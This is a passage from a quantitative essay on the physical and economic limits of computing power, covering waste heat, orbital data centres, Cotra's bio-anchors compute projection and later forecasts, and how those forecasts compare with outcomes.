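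The formula leaves out most of the climate system, but its results are reasonably close to those of a detailed simulation. For industrial regions that release 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gives 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulation gives 0.44 to 0.54. The time estimates are more reliable than the temperatures, because doubling or halving the tolerable heat changes them by only 35 years at 2% growth.

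Balbi and Lingam's estimate of the highest power an Earth-like planet can use and stay habitable, about 3 × 10^14 to 10^15 watts, also looks wrong. That is 0.6 to 2 watts per square metre, which by their own formula would warm the Earth by only 0.2 to 0.6 degrees. They probably entered the habitable range of sunlight as a multiple of what the Earth receives, when the equation needs watts per square metre. Correcting this raises the limit to several times 10^17 watts, but that is the power at which a planet that starts out very cold loses its water, so it is far too high for the present Earth.

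Solar power causes less warming because most of the sunlight would have heated the planet anyway. Only the part that the ground and clouds would have reflected is new heat. Perfectly black and efficient panels would add 0.3 joules of heat for every joule of electricity. Real panels turn perhaps a quarter of the light into electricity, so they absorb four joules to deliver one and add about 1.2 joules of heat. A nuclear power station that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds three joules of heat for every joule it delivers. Panels that absorbed all the Earth's sunlight would warm the planet by 27 degrees, so nobody could use all the sunlight listed in the table and keep the Earth as it is.

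### How soon growth would reach the limits

Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper by the astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams and two colleagues. They estimated that computing used power equal to 2 × 10^-7 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that if computing kept growing exponentially, it would need the equivalent of all that sunlight, 10^17 watts, in about a century. That implies computing's power use would grow about 17% a year.

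Other data give similar rates. The International Energy Agency's projection for data centres amounts to growth of 15% a year, at which power use would match the Earth's sunlight in 110 years. *Bit operations*, a later post on Laughlin's website, uses a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Over 20 years, their efficiency rose about 1,000-fold and the combined speed of the top ten rose a little less than 10,000-fold, so their power use rose almost tenfold, or about 12% a year. AI chip capacity is growing much faster. If it rises 2.5-fold a year and the chips' efficiency rises 1.4-fold, their power use rises 1.8-fold a year and would match the Earth's sunlight in 26 years, though spending would run out long before then.

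The post also projects that supercomputers will reach the Landauer limit in about 50 years. That assumes efficiency improves by more than seven orders of magnitude without interruption, although ordinary chips would reach the CMOS limit after about 15 years. Once efficiency stops rising, power use has to grow as fast as computing. Centauri Dreams reports that, without reversible computers, Laughlin and Adams see two ways to avoid the crisis. Either the economy stops growing, or it grows without using ever more computing.

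They also describe a far larger power supply, a star of moderate mass near the end of its life. Such a star throws off carbon-rich dust, which a civilisation could turn into a cloud of tiny computers. The cloud would process up to 3 × 10^50 bits a second. At the Landauer limit and about 150 kelvin, this would take roughly 1,000 times the Sun's present power output. The cloud would far exceed the highest estimate of the computing needed to repeat evolution, but it could be built only in the remote future and around a suitable star.

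In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman derive an even more distant limit from the expansion of the universe. Because the expansion is accelerating, most galaxies will move out of reach forever, and a civilisation could collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The expansion also fills space with radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, the lowest temperature at which a computer could run without refrigeration. Dividing the energy by the Landauer minimum at that temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed over the universe's whole future.

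Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot last more than 600 years. Growing from a single bit to 10^120 bits takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at 18 months per doubling. Starting instead from a year of computation by today's AI chips leaves about 450 years.

Computing would reach the limits of the solar system's energy long before those of the universe. If computing doubled every 18 months, it would grow from today's stock to the highest ceiling for the Sun, 8 × 10^45 FLOP/s, in about 116 years. The limits of the universe are therefore irrelevant until computing uses energy from beyond the solar system.

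### Computing in orbit

Satellites can collect sunlight that would miss the Earth and radiate their heat directly into space. Several companies are now testing AI chips in orbit. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a satellite, built with the imaging company Planet, that carries four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month one of these chips had answered a prompt, which Beals (2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*) calls the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit. The start-up Starcloud had run chips in orbit in 2025, according to Bain & Company.

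SpaceX has the largest plan. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* reports that in November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised the company to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, with the first due by 2033. SpaceX calls the constellation Starmind. The satellites will be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026), *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

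Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has described the goal as launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. That would add 100 gigawatts a year, twice what all AI chips use now. He expects orbit to become the cheapest place for AI within two or three years and thinks it is possible to reach a terawatt of launches a year.

van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, finds parts of this plausible. A gigawatt of data centre on Earth costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build. At Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt in orbit weighs 10,000 tonnes, and at the $200 per kilogram expected of SpaceX's Starship rocket it would cost only $2 billion to launch. But free sunlight saves little money, because five years of electricity on Earth cost less than a tenth as much as construction. Orbit has to save mainly on power equipment,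 cooling and buildings.

The weight is a weak point. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). A megawatt of computing needs 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. Van Berkel's simpler formulas imply less than half the area of each, partly because they ignore the heat that radiators absorb. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launching a gigawatt at $200 per kilogram would cost $8 billion.

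Turyshev then calculates how much an orbital data centre can cost per kilogram without exceeding the cost of infrastructure on Earth, which is $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt of computing. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, that leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the spacecraft. Launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs about $15,600 per kilowatt without its computing equipment, which would leave only $390 per kilogram.

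Most other estimates also turn on the price of a launch:

- Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* finds that solar power in orbit matches present off-grid power on Earth at about $250 per kilogram and beats every source on Earth at about $50. Both depend on SpaceX reusing Starship as routinely as it reuses Falcon.
- Deutsche Bank's analysts put the costs other than computing hardware at six times those on Earth now, 1.2 times in 2029 and 0.6 times in 2032, as 龙 reports in *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！这家投行搭了太空数据中心的成本模型*. They assume that launches fall to $398 per kilogram by 2029 and $170 by 2032.
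- The consultancy BCG puts the extra cost at 2.5 to 3 times today and doubts that orbit will ever compete on price, although it could be technically feasible at scale in five to ten years.
- Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data-centre energy, said in November 2026 that orbit could cost up to 100 times as much, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*.

The optimistic cases all need launch prices that nobody has yet achieved, so orbit is unlikely to add much computing power this decade.

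Orbital computing also suits some tasks better than others. Training a large model needs thousands of racks that constantly exchange data, while each satellite in van Berkel's designs has laser links to only four or six neighbours. Van Berkel concludes that running finished models in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to compete. A simulation of evolution might fit the network better, because most animals interact only with others nearby. The simulation would also send little data to the ground.

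Even if plans for orbital computing fully succeeded, it would use far less power than the Sun could supply. A million satellites at 100 kilowatts each would supply 10^11 watts. If SpaceX launched a terawatt a year and each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 5 terawatts, about 100 times the power of today's AI chips but only a quarter of the world's energy use. Using that much power on the ground would warm the planet by a few thousandths of a degree, so waste heat hardly matters at this scale. Orbit does avoid delays with permits and grid connections.

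If a terawatt of satellites were replaced each year, at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, 10 million tonnes of old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere every year. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes a year left enough aluminium oxide to change temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5 degrees.

At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, generating Type I power in orbit would take 10^11 tonnes of satellites. SpaceX would need 100,000 years to launch that much at a million tonnes a year, even if nothing wore out. A project on that scale would have to make its panels and chips in space, using material from the Moon, asteroids or other planets. Capturing the Sun's whole output would also require much lighter hardware, because at the same weight per kilowatt the satellites would weigh nearly two-thirds as much as the Earth.

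## Long-range projections that combine growth, spending and hardware

Physical limits cap how much computing power could exist, but forecasters also estimate how much people will pay for by a given date. They multiply a budget by the amount of computing a dollar buys, and let both change over decades. The best-known projection of this kind runs to 2100 and comes from the same report as the evolution anchor.

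### Cotra's model of affordable compute

To estimate when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, Cotra also projected how much compute a developer could pay for in each year. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts from 2021, treats affordability as depending on three factors: the price of compute, the amount a developer would spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress. The first two determine physical compute, and estimating them requires seven inputs.

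| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 10^17 in 2020, doubled twice |
| Time for the price to halve | 2.5 years | a compromise between older and recent trends |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 10^24 | judgement |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | ten doublings from about $1 million in 2020 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years | $100 billion by 2040 |
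| Spending cap | 1% of the largest economy's output | Manhattan Project and Apollo |
| Growth of that economy | 3% a year | recent American average |

In 2020 an Nvidia V100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and performed up to 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Cotra assumed that training used a third of that speed, which gives 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, close to her rounded starting price.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasoning that a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on transformative AI by 2040. The largest technology companies already held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, and each could perhaps borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion for a project this valuable. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take part of the money, leaving about $100 billion for the final training run. To grow from $1 billion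 to $100 billion in 15 years, spending must double every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, which gives $181 billion in 2040.

Cotra capped spending on a single run at 1% of a year's output. In choosing this cap, she noted that the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's output, spread over five years, and Apollo about 3.6% over its four peak years. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes the cap as 1% a year for up to five years, which would allow five times as much.

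The price forecast has the weakest support. Cotra identified improvements that could make computing about 144 times cheaper over 20 years:

- a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors;
- a factor of 6 from chips designed for AI;
- a factor of 2 from chip makers recovering their research costs over more years;
- a factor of 2 from buyers keeping each chip for longer;
- a factor of 2 from larger production runs and further optimisation.

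A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the 2.5 years Cotra used. It would give about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar around 2040. The remaining 4.8 orders of magnitude to the ceiling depended on technologies that did not yet exist in useful form, such as optical or reversible computers, and on improvements that nobody had thought of. Cotra had consulted no hardware experts and considered these price forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken". She published the report in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

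Accounts of the report differ on two inputs. Epoch AI describes the price as levelling off after six orders of magnitude of progress, but a ceiling of 10^24 is 6.4 orders of magnitude above the 2025 price and seven above the 2020 price. Hadshar's comparison lists a spending doubling time of 2.5 years, but the passage it quotes from Cotra gives two years. Neither difference changes the result for 2100 by more than one order of magnitude.

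### Rebuilding the projection by hand

With t as the number of years after 2025, the projection is:

FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^17 × 2^(t/2.5), up to 10^24

spending = $1 billion × 2^(t/2), up to 1% × output in 2025 × 1.03^t

compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

American output was about $21 trillion in 2020. Growth of 3% a year would bring it to $24.3 trillion in 2025, measured in 2020 dollars, so the cap starts at $243 billion.

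| Year | FLOP per dollar | Spending on one run | Compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10^27 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $181 billion | 5 × 10^30 |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10^20 | $509 billion | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2060 | 6.6 × 10^21 | $684 billion | 4 × 10^33 |
| 2080 | 10^24 | $1.2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^36 |
| 2100 | 10^24 | $2.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10^36 |

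Cotra used smooth S-shaped curves, whereas growth in these formulas stops suddenly. Applying such a curve to FLOP per dollar itself roughly halves compute around 2078, when FLOP per dollar would otherwise reach its ceiling, but barely changes compute by 2100.

Compute grows by 9.7 orders of magnitude from 2025 to 2100. Cheaper hardware contributes 6.4 of them, the rise in the spending share 2.4 and economic growth 1.0. Compute grows by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year until 2042, when the spending share reaches its cap. Growth then slows to 0.13 a year until the price of hardware reaches its limit in 2078. After that, only economic growth adds compute, at 0.013 orders of magnitude a year.

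The result for 2100 is 4.7 orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. Economic growth of 3% a year would take another 360 years to close that gap. Cotra closed it by assuming better algorithms, which she expected to halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a total reduction of one to five orders of magnitude depending on the anchor. The evolution anchor had the highest limit, which would lower its requirement to 10^36 FLOP and make it affordable around 2080. Because the savings come from searching in a different way, they help someone who wants transformative AI but not someone who wants to repeat evolution faithfully.

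### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one input and leaves the others as Cotra had them.

| Change | Compute in 2100, FLOP | Effect, orders of magnitude | Gap to the evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10^36 | 0 | 4.7 |
| No economic growth | 2.4 × 10^35 | −1.0 | 5.6 |
| Growth of 10% a year | 3.1 × 10^38 | +2.1 | 2.5 |
| Cap of 0.1% of output | 2.2 × 10^35 | −1.0 | 5.7 |
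| Cap of 10% | 2.2 × 10^37 | +1.0 | 3.7 |
| Cap of 38%, as in 1944 | 8.5 × 10^37 | +1.6 | 3.1 |
| Ceiling of 10^22 FLOP per dollar | 2.2 × 10^34 | −2.0 | 6.7 |
| Ceiling of 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^38 | +2.0 | 2.7 |
| No ceiling | 9.6 × 10^38 | +2.6 | 2.0 |

No single change closes the gap. Growth of 10% a year would help almost as much as removing the hardware ceiling, but it would make the American economy about 1,300 times its present size. Basing the cap on world output, which is about four times American output, would add 0.6 orders of magnitude.

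The row with a ceiling of 10^22 deserves more weight than its place in the table suggests, because a dollar of electricity buys only about 10^22 FLOP at the 16-bit limit for ordinary chips. Even if hardware were free, Cotra's ceiling of 10^24 would require about 75 times as many FLOP per dollar of electricity as that limit allows. Reaching it therefore depends on a successor to today's transistors or on electricity at a small fraction of its present price.

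The starting values do not affect the result for 2100, as long as spending and price both reach their limits before then. In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, almost ten times her old figure, because newer chips did two to three times as much per dollar, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and training used about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. With the new estimate and the same ceiling, price progress ends about eight years earlier, in 2070, and compute in 2100 is unchanged.

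Slower trends matter more, because they may never reach the limits. Hadshar used forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which about 30 of the 80 participating superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, answered the relevant questions. Their median answers imply that at the start a dollar buys 7 × 10^17 FLOP and the largest run costs $35 million, with the price of computation halving every 4.1 years and spending doubling every 8.4 years. With these inputs, the formulas above give spending of $17 billion in 2100 and a largest run of 3.8 × 10^33 FLOP, nearly three orders of magnitude less than Cotra's. Lower spending accounts for 2.1 of those orders of magnitude.

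In Cotra's full model, replacing her inputs with the superforecasters', including their forecast of faster algorithmic progress, lowers the chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2100 from 78% to 60%. The drop is modest because her estimates of the computing power required span so many orders of magnitude that having a few orders of magnitude less rules out only some of them. The comparison is loose because the tournament asked about retail chip prices, which are higher than large buyers pay, and only covered the years to 2050.

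### Price gains that fade

Other forecasters also multiply spending by computation per dollar, but change how each grows. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* lets the user set investment, price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* replaces Cotra's hardware ceiling with gains that diminish over time. It starts in 2020 with 10^17 FLOP per dollar and a $10 million training run. Spending triples every three years at first, then levels off at either $1 billion or $100 billion (about a thousandth of world output).

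FLOP per dollar starts by growing 1.32-fold a year, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. In three of the four scenarios that rate declines exponentially until it is 5% of its original value in 2030, 2050 or 2200. If this takes T years, the gain after t years is:

0.12 × (T/3) × (1 − e^(−3t/T)) orders of magnitude

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The essay keeps the spending cap fixed and treats economic growth as a further fall in price, which gives the same result as a growing budget. Growth of 3% a year adds one order of magnitude by 2100. The table applies the formula starting in 2020 and assumes that spending has already reached its cap.

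| Price gains fade by | Economic growth | Gain by 2100, orders of magnitude | FLOP for $1 billion | FLOP for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | none | 0.4 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^28 |
| 2050 | 3% | 2.2 | 1.7 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^30 |
| 2200 | 3% | 6.4 | 2.3 × 10^32 | 2.3 × 10^34 |
| never | 3% | 10.4 | 2.7 × 10^36 | 2.7 × 10^38 |

The essay describes the 2200 scenario as a rough match for Cotra's six orders of magnitude, and the formula gives about the same figure. The lowest result in the table is already out of date, since training Grok 4 took twice as much compute. The results span 12 orders of magnitude, two from the choice of spending cap and ten from the assumptions about price gains and growth. Even the most favourable combination is 2.6 orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor.

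The essay leaves out algorithmic progress because it argues that by the time developers have as much compute as nature used, they will be roughly as good as nature at turning it into intelligence. Today's algorithms might be good enough if developers had that much compute now. If getting it takes 20 years, algorithms will have improved, but the comparison with nature already accounts for that, so adding algorithmic progress would count it twice. The argument depends on the claim about nature, which nobody can test in advance, but leaving out algorithmic progress makes the essay's figures directly comparable with other estimates of physical compute.

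### Projecting the world's stock of chips

Unlike the projections so far, which concern one training run, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects all the AI computing power in the world, to estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits it could run. It starts with a year's production of chips, equivalent to about five million of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Chips last at least five years, and after that a third of the remaining chips drop out each year. If production never changed, the stock would level off at seven or eight times yearly output.

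Five scenarios then multiply this base by a gain in FLOP per dollar and a rise in yearly spending on chips:

| Scenario | Gain in FLOP per dollar | Rise in spending | Level in 2050, FLOP/s | Gap to the evolution anchor for a year's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | none | none | 1.0 × 10^23 | 10.5 |
| Rather conservative | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 | 9.2 |
| Moderate | 16-fold | 10-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8.0 |
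| Rather optimistic | 64-fold | 25-fold | 4.0 × 10^26 | 6.9 |
| Highly optimistic | 512-fold | 50-fold | 3.1 × 10^27 | 6.0 |

Multiplying the first row by the two gains gives the other levels to within a factor of 2.4. In the moderate scenario, for example, 16 × 10 × 1.0 × 10^23 is 1.6 × 10^25, half the published figure. That is close enough, because the scenarios span more than four orders of magnitude.

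The spending assumption is cautious. A 50-fold rise brings yearly spending on chips to about $5 trillion, or 4% of today's world output, which Shiller compares with present worldwide spending on information technology. Raising the share to 38% would add another order of magnitude but still leave a gap of five orders of magnitude.

Shiller also considers whether there is enough electricity. One per cent of the world's supply could run enough Blackwell chips for about 10^23 FLOP/s, so the most conservative scenario needs neither more efficient chips nor more than that share of electricity. The highest scenario, 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP/s, would use 10^13 watts even with ordinary chips at their estimated limit, which is three times the world's present electricity supply. Shiller expects energy to become a serious constraint somewhere above 10^24 FLOP/s. The scenarios exclude any speed-up from AI that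 designs better hardware, so Shiller treats them as lower bounds.

### A model with feedback

In all of these projections the forecaster chooses the growth rate, the budget and the price trend, whereas *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, calculates them together. In the model, a planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into hardware and software, to make people as well off as possible over time. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

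The share of tasks automated rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The user sets the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task, and how many orders of magnitude below that level automation begins to spread. If that gap is four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start.

Hardware improves through research, as in semi-endogenous growth theory, but the pace slows as efficiency nears a maximum:

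actual growth rate = unconstrained rate × (orders of magnitude left) / (orders of magnitude left at the start)

Progress runs at half speed when it is halfway to the maximum. If the unconstrained rate is steady, progress fades exponentially, as in *Simplified bio-anchors*. With Cotra's halving time and ceiling, a gradual slowdown yields 4.8 orders of magnitude of improvement by 2100, compared with 6.4 if prices fall at full speed until progress reaches the ceiling. That difference of 1.6 orders of magnitude is larger than the effect of a century of 3% economic growth.

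Rapid expansion also costs more. If I is the value of the new chips at ordinary prices and x is proportional to the computing power they add as a share of the existing stock, the planner pays:

I × ((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χ × x)

*GATE* uses values of χ above 2. For example, if χ = 3 and x equals the expansion, buying as much computing power in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times the ordinary price, and buying nine times the existing amount costs 37 times the ordinary price. A planner would therefore spread a large programme over many years. The stock of chips depreciates by 30% a year, so with steady purchases it never exceeds about 3.3 years' worth of purchases.

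The model also caps usable computing power on Earth at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, to allow for waste heat. This cap assumes energy use equal to 1% of the sunlight that reaches the planet and an efficiency of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/J, the estimated limit for ordinary chips on 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the cap would be about 1.6 × 10^37 FLOP a year. Even at the higher cap, the evolution anchor would take 500 years. Feedback could therefore help the world reach the cap sooner, but closing the remaining gap of 2.7 orders of magnitude would require a longer run, a better kind of chip or more of the sun's energy.

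*GATE* leaves out productivity growth from anything except AI, so it has no equivalent of the steady 3% growth in the other projections. The planner in the basic version knows the future and values every benefit of research, whereas real investors are uncertain and cannot capture all of those benefits. Optional settings reduce investment to allow for both problems. The compute required for full automation is still an input, and it is at least as uncertain as anything in Cotra's report.

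### Why the inputs move together

The four projections differ mainly in what the forecaster has to assume:

| Projection | Assumed | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | growth, spending path and cap, price trend and ceiling, requirement | when the compute becomes affordable |
| *Simplified bio-anchors* | growth, spending cap, when price gains fade | compute for one run in each year |
| Shiller | price gains, rise in chip spending, chip lifetimes | world computing power |
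| *GATE* | returns to research, physical limits, requirement for automation, the planner's preferences | growth, spending, price trend and computing power |

Treating growth, spending and hardware as separate inputs makes a projection easy to follow and check, but it also allows combinations that are very unlikely. For example, in the table of single changes, hardware still becomes 2.5 million times more cost-effective when the economy stops growing in 2025.

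In the past, each tenfold rise in research effort came with an increase of about 5.4 orders of magnitude in chip density. If price-performance responds in the same way, Cotra's projected improvement of 6.4 orders would require about 15 times as much research as today. A stagnant economy could supply that only by giving research a far larger share of its people and income. If research effort only tripled, price-performance would improve by 2.6 orders, and compute in 2100 would be 3.7 × 10^31 FLOP. In that case, zero growth would lower compute in 2100 by 4.8 orders of magnitude instead of one.

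Spending also depends on the other inputs. Investors pay for larger training runs when earlier ones earn money, so good outcomes tend to occur together. Cheaper hardware changes how much investors want to buy. As in *GATE*, a very large order can also raise the price of chips, which partly offsets the gain from a bigger budget.

The assumption of steady 3% growth until 2100 is also hard to apply to the evolution anchor. Most of Cotra's anchors need far less compute than evolution did, so AI that needs less compute would probably have changed the growth rate before anyone could afford to match evolution. The assumption makes sense in her model because she was looking for the date when AI first transforms the economy, and growth before that date should be fairly normal. A projection for a gap this large has to include the economic effects of AI or explain why there are none.

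These links also widen the range of plausible results. Suppose the standard deviation is one order of magnitude for growth, one for the spending share and two for hardware. The combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1 + 4), or about 2.4 orders, if the three are independent, and four orders if they are perfectly correlated. Cotra's model has no such range for affordability because it uses a single number for each input. Its uncertainty comes from the amount of computation required.

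Under favourable assumptions of 10% annual growth, a 10% spending cap and a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per dollar, Cotra's formulas give 3.1 × 10^41 FLOP in 2100, enough to complete the evolution anchor three times. Any one of these changes alone leaves a gap of at least 2.5 orders of magnitude. But at today's electricity price, the FLOP-per-dollar ceiling requires at least 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/J, more than a simple multiplier could achieve at the Landauer limit if every switch erased a bit.

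## Forecasts compared with outcomes

Cotra's report is six years old, so its forecasts for the first few years can now be compared with what happened, but nobody can yet check a projection for 2100.

### Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates

In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development. His report for Open Philanthropy multiplies software quality, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in both models with Epoch AI's data. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that both forecasters came close on spending and price-performance but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was 200%.

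| Quantity | Forecast growth per year | Observed growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The forecast of effective compute was too low by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year. Algorithms account for 0.36 orders of magnitude, or about three-quarters of the error. Part of the rest came from longer training runs, which neither forecaster had included.

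The forecast of 3.6-fold growth is hard to reconcile with Cotra's own inputs. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, those inputs imply that effective compute would grow about 6.9-fold a year until 2025 and 2.4-fold a year afterwards. Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as the observed growth in physical compute, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

Cotra's inputs imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, a difference of only 0.1 orders of magnitude, but two larger errors partly cancelled. At the 2026 rental price that MIT FutureTech used, training Grok 4 would cost about $525 million, roughly half the $1 billion Cotra expected, but each dollar would buy more than twice as much computation as she expected.

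Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study of programs that classify images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early program called AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because she thought a broad ability would be harder to improve than a narrow one. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction and accounts for almost a third of the error in her forecast of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI attributes the recent threefold annual gains to new training techniques and better data.

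Crox found that Davidson's model, updated with new data, predicts artificial general intelligence in 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date only to 2034, and the rest of the change came from cutting the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. The error in forecasting algorithms hardly matters for anyone who wants to repeat evolution faithfully, because the relevant forecast is Cotra's for physical compute, which has been fairly accurate so far.

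*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gives about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic, and forecasts that the price of computation will halve every three to four years or more slowly. Measured from the Nvidia V100 in 2020 to a rented H100 in 2026, the price has halved about every 2.3 years, slightly faster than Cotra's forecast of 2.5 years. But the disagreement is about a 50-year period, most of which is still to come.

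The same critic objected to Cotra's use of a single number for each trend, as did Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, according to Alexander. This criticism has held up better. Her model gave dates as early as today's typical forecast less than a 10% chance, mainly because it treated one poorly researched number as fixed.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. The participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The organisers did not ask how much compute transformative AI would need, but some questions covered other inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar ran the model with the answers. The table compares the superforecasters'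 median answers with Cotra's figures and what has happened so far.

| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 4 × 10^17 in 2025, later raised to 3.8 × 10^18 | 10^18 to 8 × 10^18 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | about $500 million in 2025 |
| Time for prices to halve | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years, 2023–2025 |
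| Time for spending to double | 8.4 years | 2 years | about 0.6 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | about 0.6 years |

The observed FLOP per dollar varies widely depending on what the price includes and how fast the chip is assumed to run. The low figure assumes a rented H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, and the high figure counts only the price of a chip that runs at peak speed for five years. The superforecasters' figure and Cotra's original one are too low by either measure, but her 2022 revision falls within the range.

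The superforecasters did worst on spending. Their medians imply the most expensive training run would cost about $300 million in 2050, but Grok 4 probably cost more than that to train in 2025. Hadshar reports that many of them estimated the current cost and then applied a modest multiplier. Some used outdated hardware prices, so they predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. By July 2023, their forecasts for 2024 were already wrong on both FLOP per dollar and the cost of the largest run. Cotra's spending forecast was much closer, though she made it two years before theirs.

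With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI becomes affordable by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, however, the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by that date at 3.75%. The survey's definition of transformative AI required a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, whereas the model estimates only when someone could pay for the training run. Assuming such AI cannot arrive before its compute is affordable, the two figures are consistent if the forecasters saw about an 11% chance that affordable compute would lead to that growth by 2070. They may also have rejected Cotra's estimates of the compute required.

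The survey answers are not entirely consistent with one another either. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, less than they gave for the same event by 2070. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 13%, more than three times the chance they gave for transformative AI. The 3.75% is therefore weak evidence about growth this century, and Hadshar's 35% does not represent what the forecasters believed.

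### Warnings that the money would run out

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could pay for that. He put the cost of the largest experiment, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. As hardware became cheaper, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set the ceiling at $20 billion for a company, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development, and at $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of output. The time to reach a ceiling is:

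years = log10(ceiling / present cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

Carey concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years. A company could sustain it for 3.7 to 4.6 years, since a 2,000-fold increase is about 3.3 factors of ten. The government could sustain it for five to six years. If chips became 1,000 times better than the trend, that would add another three to four years.

He added that simulating the evolution of nervous systems would still be decades away. His low estimate of the computation needed, converted from his units, is 3 × 10^41 FLOP. This matches the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range because he multiplied their neuron count by one FLOP/s per neuron.

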